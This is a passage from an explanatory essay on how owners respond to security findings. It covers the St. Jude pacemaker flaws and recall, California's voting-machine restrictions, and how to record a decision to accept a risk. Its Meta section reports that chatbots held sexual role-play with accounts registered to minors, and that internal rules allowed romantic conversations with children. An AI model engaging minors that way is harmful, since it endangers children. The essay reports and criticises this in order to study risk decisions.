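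St. Jude's main argument was that the accusations were false, which goes further than calling a test unrealistic. Researchers at the University of Michigan gave this argument some independent support. They repeated the experiments and reached "strikingly different conclusions", according to MD+DI's *St. Jude Sues Over Cybersecurity Accusations*. Muddy Waters had presented error messages as proof that an attack had crashed a defibrillator, but the Michigan team found that the same messages appear when the device isn't plugged in properly.

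This was a good reason to doubt the alleged crash, and the short sellers' motive was a good reason to check their claims carefully, but neither showed that the devices were secure. Abbott completed its purchase in January 2017 and released a software update soon afterwards. On 29 August, a year after the accusations, it released new firmware (the software built into a device) for the pacemakers. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) credits MedSec with finding the flaws and says that an outside security firm had verified the fix.

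The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued a safety alert the same day. The voluntary recall covered 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. An expert quoted in Nextgov's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017) called it the first recall of this kind to affect implanted devices. Patients needed to visit a clinic for an update, which took about three minutes and did not require surgery. Abbott and the FDA advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution. The American Hospital Association (2017) told its members that nobody had reported harm to a patient from these flaws.

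At three minutes per patient, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would take about 23,000 hours, not counting travel or the rest of the appointment. The update also carried a medical risk. In Abbott's earlier firmware updates, about 0.161% of devices failed to complete the update and went back to the old version, 0.023% lost their settings, and 0.003% stopped working altogether. At those rates, about 750 of the 465,000 pacemakers would need a second attempt, about 107 would lose their settings, and about 14 would stop working.

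If a pacemaker failure during the update were as harmful as one caused by an attacker, and the update removed all risk of attack, a patient would benefit from updating when their chance of being attacked exceeded 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. The true threshold is probably lower, because the update happens in a clinic, where staff can treat a failure. But a failure during the update would be more dangerous for a patient whose heart depends on the pacemaker for every beat than for one who needs it occasionally.

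The FDA recommended that doctors discuss the update's risks and benefits with patients at their next scheduled visit and decide whether it suited each patient. This was sensible because the update could injure people and nobody was known to have carried out the attack. It also meant that some patients would go without the update for months or permanently.

Abbott's lawsuit against the short seller Muddy Waters continued after the pacemaker recall. Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* (September 2017) noted that Abbott was still pursuing the case even though the FDA's alert seemed to vindicate Muddy Waters. Abbott later settled, then issued another security patch for some of the heart devices. It could repair the pacemakers without conceding that its critics had described the flaws accurately or behaved well.

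### Meta's chatbots

Meta did not need a regulator's approval to offer its chatbots to teenagers. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal published the results of several months of test conversations with them. Some of the chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors, sometimes in celebrities' voices.

Meta dismissed the tests as manufactured and said they described a hypothetical use of its product. It estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over a 30-day period. It also blocked minors' accounts from sexual role-play with its main assistant and limited explicit conversations in the celebrity voices.

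These responses were consistent. Meta was arguing that such conversations were rare, but a rare failure can still be worth fixing if the fix is easy. Restricting what a chatbot says to teenagers is much easier than replacing voting machines in 21 counties or updating pacemakers already implanted in patients.

But the 0.02% figure was weak support for the word "hypothetical". It amounts to 200 responses in every million, and a service as large as Meta's produces many millions. It is also an average over all teenagers, so it does not show how easily a teenager who wanted such a conversation could have one.

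In August 2025 Meta confirmed to Reuters that its internal rules had allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, and said it had removed those passages. This made it harder to blame the Journal's results on manipulation by the testers, since some of the behaviour was close to what the rules had permitted. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it developed a new version, implying that it had come to consider the April changes insufficient.

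### Who could overrule the owner

| | California, 2007 | St. Jude, 2016–17 | Meta, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The state's chief election official | The manufacturer, with the FDA overseeing the recall | The company |
| First result | Restricted use, with about 40 conditions | Software updates and a voluntary recall | Limits on sexual role-play for minors |
| Time to that result | A week from the test reports | About 5 months to the first update and 12 to the pacemaker recall | By the time the Journal published |
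| Did the owner drop its objection? | No, although Sequoia and Hart agreed to comply | Not publicly, and its lawsuit continued after the recall | No |

Bowen acted fastest among those who faced an expensive remedy, mainly because the law gave her a deadline. She also did not have to persuade the vendors, and because California's counties had bought their own machines, she could restrict them without reversing a purchasing decision of her own. In Georgia, the secretary of state's office was defending a system it had chosen for the whole state, and it put off a security update until after the next presidential election.

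She could act quickly partly because she restricted the machines instead of waiting for the vendors to repair them. Abbott had to write new firmware and have it verified, which would have taken time even if St. Jude had accepted MedSec's findings immediately. It is unclear how much of the year's delay came from the dispute.

The courts had little influence on whether the owners' objections succeeded. California's judges ruled on how Bowen had made her rules, the St. Jude case ended in a settlement, and the federal judge in Georgia dismissed the plaintiffs' case for lack of standing. A judge can decide who has the authority to act, or whether somebody made a false statement, without deciding how likely an attack is. Litigation can help in other ways, as in Georgia, where a court order gave the testers access.

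Purchasers can have more influence if they set terms before they buy. San Diego's contract made Diebold responsible for the consequences of losing state approval, even if the company disputed the tests. A hospital that buys pacemakers or drug cabinets could similarly require the manufacturer to repair any flaw that an agreed third party reproduces by a set deadline, and to pay for a replacement if the repair is late.

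None of these owners withdrew its objection, so a repair is poor evidence that an owner has changed its mind, and a public refusal to concede is equally poor evidence that it won't act. Other owners accept a finding but fail to act on it. One weapons programme had corrected only 1 of 20 known flaws by its next test. These are well-known cases, and disputes that received less publicity may have gone differently.

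### What a risk acceptance should record

Sometimes the owner is right to leave a flaw open, because the break-even calculation can favour waiting and a repair may be more dangerous than the attack. But an owner who relies on an objection should record it so that somebody can check it later. The record should include the objection, the assumption behind it, the evidence for that assumption, the name of the person who decided, and a date or event that reopens the decision.

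In the hospital with the electronic painkiller cabinets, the head of pharmacy could restrict the technician's login to two people until a software update in the spring. Her record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Objection | A thief would not have a technician's login |
| Assumption | Only two named technicians know the login |
| Evidence | The hospital changed the login on 3 November, and the supplier confirmed that no other login opens the drawers |
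| Decider | The head of pharmacy, by name |
| Reopens | On 31 March, or earlier if either technician leaves, the evening count finds drugs missing or anyone else learns the login |

The assumption is the most important entry, because nobody can check the objection on its own. Once the pharmacist writes that only two people know the login, a colleague can ask the other ten technicians whether the old login still works.

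Whoever decides should also be answerable for the loss. An engineer who has to pay for the repair will tend to set the threshold too high if another department would suffer the theft. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, which US federal agencies use, a senior official must decide whether to accept the risk of operating a system and cannot delegate that decision. The official's written decision can include conditions of use, an end date and events that would trigger a review.

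The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar requirement for signatories that develop the most capable models. They agree to explain why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable and to describe foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. European banks must also state the risk of leaving a flaw unfixed when they report on their red-team tests.

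Bowen's approval of the InkaVote system is a good public example of much of this. She signed it under her own name, listed what the testers had done, limited the approval to one configuration and gave the vendor 15 days to submit several security plans. The approval also shows that her decision assumed Los Angeles County would not use the device to count votes, and it would no longer cover the device if the county did.

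An expiry date on a decision to accept a risk is useful because the assumptions behind the decision can fail without anyone noticing. Some assumptions fail suddenly, so it also helps to name events that would reopen the decision. Georgia's officials relied on a review that assumed strict control over the state's voting equipment. If they had recorded that assumption as their basis for accepting the risk, and listed any unauthorised access as a reason to reconsider, the discovery that outsiders had copied Coffee County's software would have reopened the decision automatically.
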